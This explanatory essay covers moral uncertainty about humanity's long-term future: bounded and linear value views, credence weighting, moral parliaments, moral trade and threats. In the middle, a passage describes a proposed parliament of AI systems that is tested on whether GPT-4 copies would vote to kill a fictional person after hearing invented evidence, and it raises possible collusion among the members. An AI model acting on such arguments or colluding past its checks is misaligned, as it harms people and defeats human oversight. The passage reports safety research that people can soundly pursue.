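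Someone who finds linear views fanatical can hold that value has an upper limit, so that extra happiness matters less and less. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, the view will be almost linear in practice. A millionaire gets nearly the same benefit from a second £10 as from the first, because neither changes her wealth much. Similarly, if the universe already contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total, so doubling it would add nearly twice as much value.

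The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of 1 and −1, and common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. A civilisation might fill 10²² stars with happiness and allow misery around just one. Its good things would be worth almost 1, but its bad things would be worth −0.5 or less, so the total would be below 0.5. On this view, a civilisation could easily create enough happiness, but to do well it would also need to have almost no suffering anywhere.

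Moorhouse and MacAskill do find one kind of view on which a wide range of futures would be mostly great. It subtracts bad things from good things, then applies a low limit to the difference humanity makes. They think it has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced some number of happy galaxies, the whole would be worth as little as extinction, yet adding one small utopia would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because the worst futures could be much further below zero than the best are above it.

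A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly. One extra utopia would then barely change the value of a million-galaxy civilisation, because it would barely change either factor. MacAskill agrees that this avoids the sudden jump, and says the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view. But he thinks it would still favour extinction, and that its limit would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution. That is awkward because a planner who cares only about the difference she makes may choose one gamble even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

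The argument shows that views with a wide target have drawbacks, but it does not rule them out, because linear views have drawbacks too, such as risking everything for a tiny chance of perfection. Someone who is surer that this gamble is bad than of any abstract principle about adding value could reasonably accept one of the stranger limited views.

A future can also score low and still be good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make good ones seem hollow. A world worth only 0.00001 of the best might still contain far more joy and freedom than people have ever known.

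### Weighting theories by credence

A planner who is unsure which theory is correct can multiply each theory's verdict by her confidence in it and add the results. In the first section's table, the hedonist gave the world of projects 2 per cent of the value of the world of bliss, and the preference theorist gave bliss 0.3 per cent of the value of projects. If each theory scores its favourite world at 1 and extinction at 0, a planner who is 60 per cent confident in hedonism gets:

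- Bliss: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.003 ≈ 0.60
- Projects: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.41

If both theories are linear, dividing the galaxies equally scores about 0.51, which is less than bliss scores, so she should still fill them all with bliss despite her doubts. Her doubts would change her choice if some mixed world scored 0.7 on both theories, because that world would score higher than bliss.

The calculation also assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on both theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on this assumption by imagining someone who divides her confidence equally between three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two, averaging 0.533. The worst feasible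 future scores −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

Suppose a decision-maker has two options. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia, which we can treat as the worst feasible future.

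| | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average, if the gap from extinction to best is equal on every view | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Average, if the gap from worst to best is equal on every view | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Her confidence in each view stays the same, but the best option changes with the choice of scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both scales because both depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On either scale, this discovery would have made the unlimited view almost irrelevant to choices about, say, one planet, because the planet would have become a much smaller fraction of the best possible future.

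They prefer a scale that gives each view the same spread of values over possible futures, or one that matches pairs of views on things they agree about, such as how bad suffering is. By their calculations, the equal-spread scale slightly favours the safe option, and matching in pairs strongly favours the ambitious one. Both give the unlimited view extra influence when all the options are better than extinction. A planner who weights theories to avoid relying entirely on one demanding value could therefore end up mostly following that value. Her choice of scale is also a value judgement about how much is at stake on each theory.

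### A moral parliament

A planner could instead imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed this idea in a 2021 report, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If the delegates bargain, each needs to know only how their own theory ranks the options, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing theories on a common scale. But under simple majority rule, 60 hedonists would outvote 40 preference theorists whenever the two groups disagreed. The minority gains influence only if the rules let it bargain or give it some chance of winning, and different rules can produce different decisions, as the voting paradoxes showed.

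Dale and Saad propose a parliament of actual AI systems to prevent a powerful AI from doing something terrible after it accepts a bad argument about the origins of its values. The parliament's members would have very different outlooks, and it would act only when a large share of them agreed. Members could affect the outside world only by voting.

In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Testers give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The group passes the test if at least one member votes against. If all three vote in favour, the designers should change the members or the rules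 and try again.

Requiring unanimity can protect the parliament from bad arguments, but it also blocks good proposals. In an invented example with three members, a bad argument that persuades each member 10 per cent of the time, independently, persuades all three only 0.1 per cent of the time. But three copies of one model may share a weakness, and if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 per cent. In the same example, if each member independently approves a good proposal 80 per cent of the time, all three approve it 51 per cent of the time. With ten members, that falls to 11 per cent.

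Dale and Saad recognise that members who debate might fall into groupthink or collude, and suggest independent votes, term limits or a human veto. They admit that the design suits only situations where waiting is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. They present its safety as a conjecture for researchers to test. The design also depends on value judgements about which outlooks should be represented and when it is safer to err by doing nothing.

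### Trade between moral views

People with different values can also divide the future between them. Forethought imagines a majority who would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a minority who want the greatest total well-being. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, each group gets almost everything it wants, because the minority gives up only one galaxy in 20 billion and the majority has little use for the rest.

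This works so well because the majority is easy to satisfy. The hedonist and the preference theorist would gain much less if both had linear views, since each would want every galaxy. They would do better to look for a use of resources that both value, such as minds that feel bliss while completing the projects they love. Forethought doubts that people with linear views will often find such hybrids, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. Trade may even be harder between similar views. Two people who worship different gods compete for the same temples, while either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

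If the correct view is linear, much depends on how many resources its supporters have before trade begins. Forethought guesses that if 1% of people have altruistic values, they might make up about 10% of those with linear preferences of any kind. If the linear groups shared most of the galaxies equally and found no hybrids, the altruists would secure only about a tenth of the best feasible value, even if they all agreed.

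Threats could undo these gains. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either outcome may be worse for him than never having met her. Even rare threats can be disastrous on views that give suffering extra weight. Suppose a galaxy of misery is a hundred times as bad as a galaxy of bliss is good. If people use 99 per cent of galaxies for bliss and 1 per cent to carry out threats, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction.

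Forethought therefore thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has some downsides. But it is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

Trade also gives people influence according to what they own, whether or not their values are correct. Like voting, it leaves out animals and future people unless someone acts for them. Before trade can begin, people have to answer the moral question of who should own the galaxies.

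### Improving what is near

A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that near-best futures are a narrow target but doubts that people should aim at them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small island. The commenter instead pictures society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and thinks the crew should improve the ship so that it reliably finds better ones. Forethought itself says that people who aim for the island will probably miss it. The commenter therefore thinks the fair comparison is between two strategies that both miss the island, one of which makes things better along the way.

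Suppose the future is on course for a value of 0.1. Steady reform would raise this to 0.12. A bold plan might achieve 1, but would leave the future at 0.05 if it failed. If the plan has a 1 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06, so reform is better. The plan is better only if its chance of success is above about 7 per cent. Nobody can estimate such chances well, and people who love an ideal may overestimate them.

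Moorhouse largely agrees. He says the island analogy wrongly suggests that only arrival matters, when life on the ship matters too. He thinks that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a useful rule of thumb for finding the highest expected value, but that people should not follow it when it favours schemes such as giving one ruler all the power and hoping for the best. He adds that taking a long shot might be wrong even if it did have the highest expected value. He hopes the two approaches will mostly recommend the same things, since concentrated power looks bad under both.

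In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), which the commenter cites, the philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a choice between a nearby improvement and a distant ideal that lies in another direction. For example, larger cages would help chickens now, but they might delay the end of factory farming if they made shoppers more comfortable about buying eggs. A campaigner would have to decide how much suffering today's chickens should bear for a better outcome that may never come.

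The product model also gives some support to modest aims. Another commenter, on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, observes that if the future depends on very many factors, people who fix one will still get others badly wrong. If every factor is at 0.5, raising one to 1 doubles the value of the future. With five factors, the value rises from about 0.03 to 0.06, but with a hundred it is still less than 10⁻²⁹. The commenter thinks it matters more to protect, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship, societies that would tend to get things right by themselves. MacAskill replies that the argument is much weaker if there are only about five factors, and that people might improve several at once.

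Local improvement still needs a standard for what counts as better. This causes little trouble while people are poor and ill, because hedonists and preference theorists agree on enough of what would be better for them. Disagreement may matter more in the settlement of space, where Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first settlers to claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have. Some environmentalists would want most galaxies left as a nature reserve, while people who think happy lives make the universe better would see that as an enormous waste. Waiting would keep both options open only if nobody else claimed the galaxies in the meantime.
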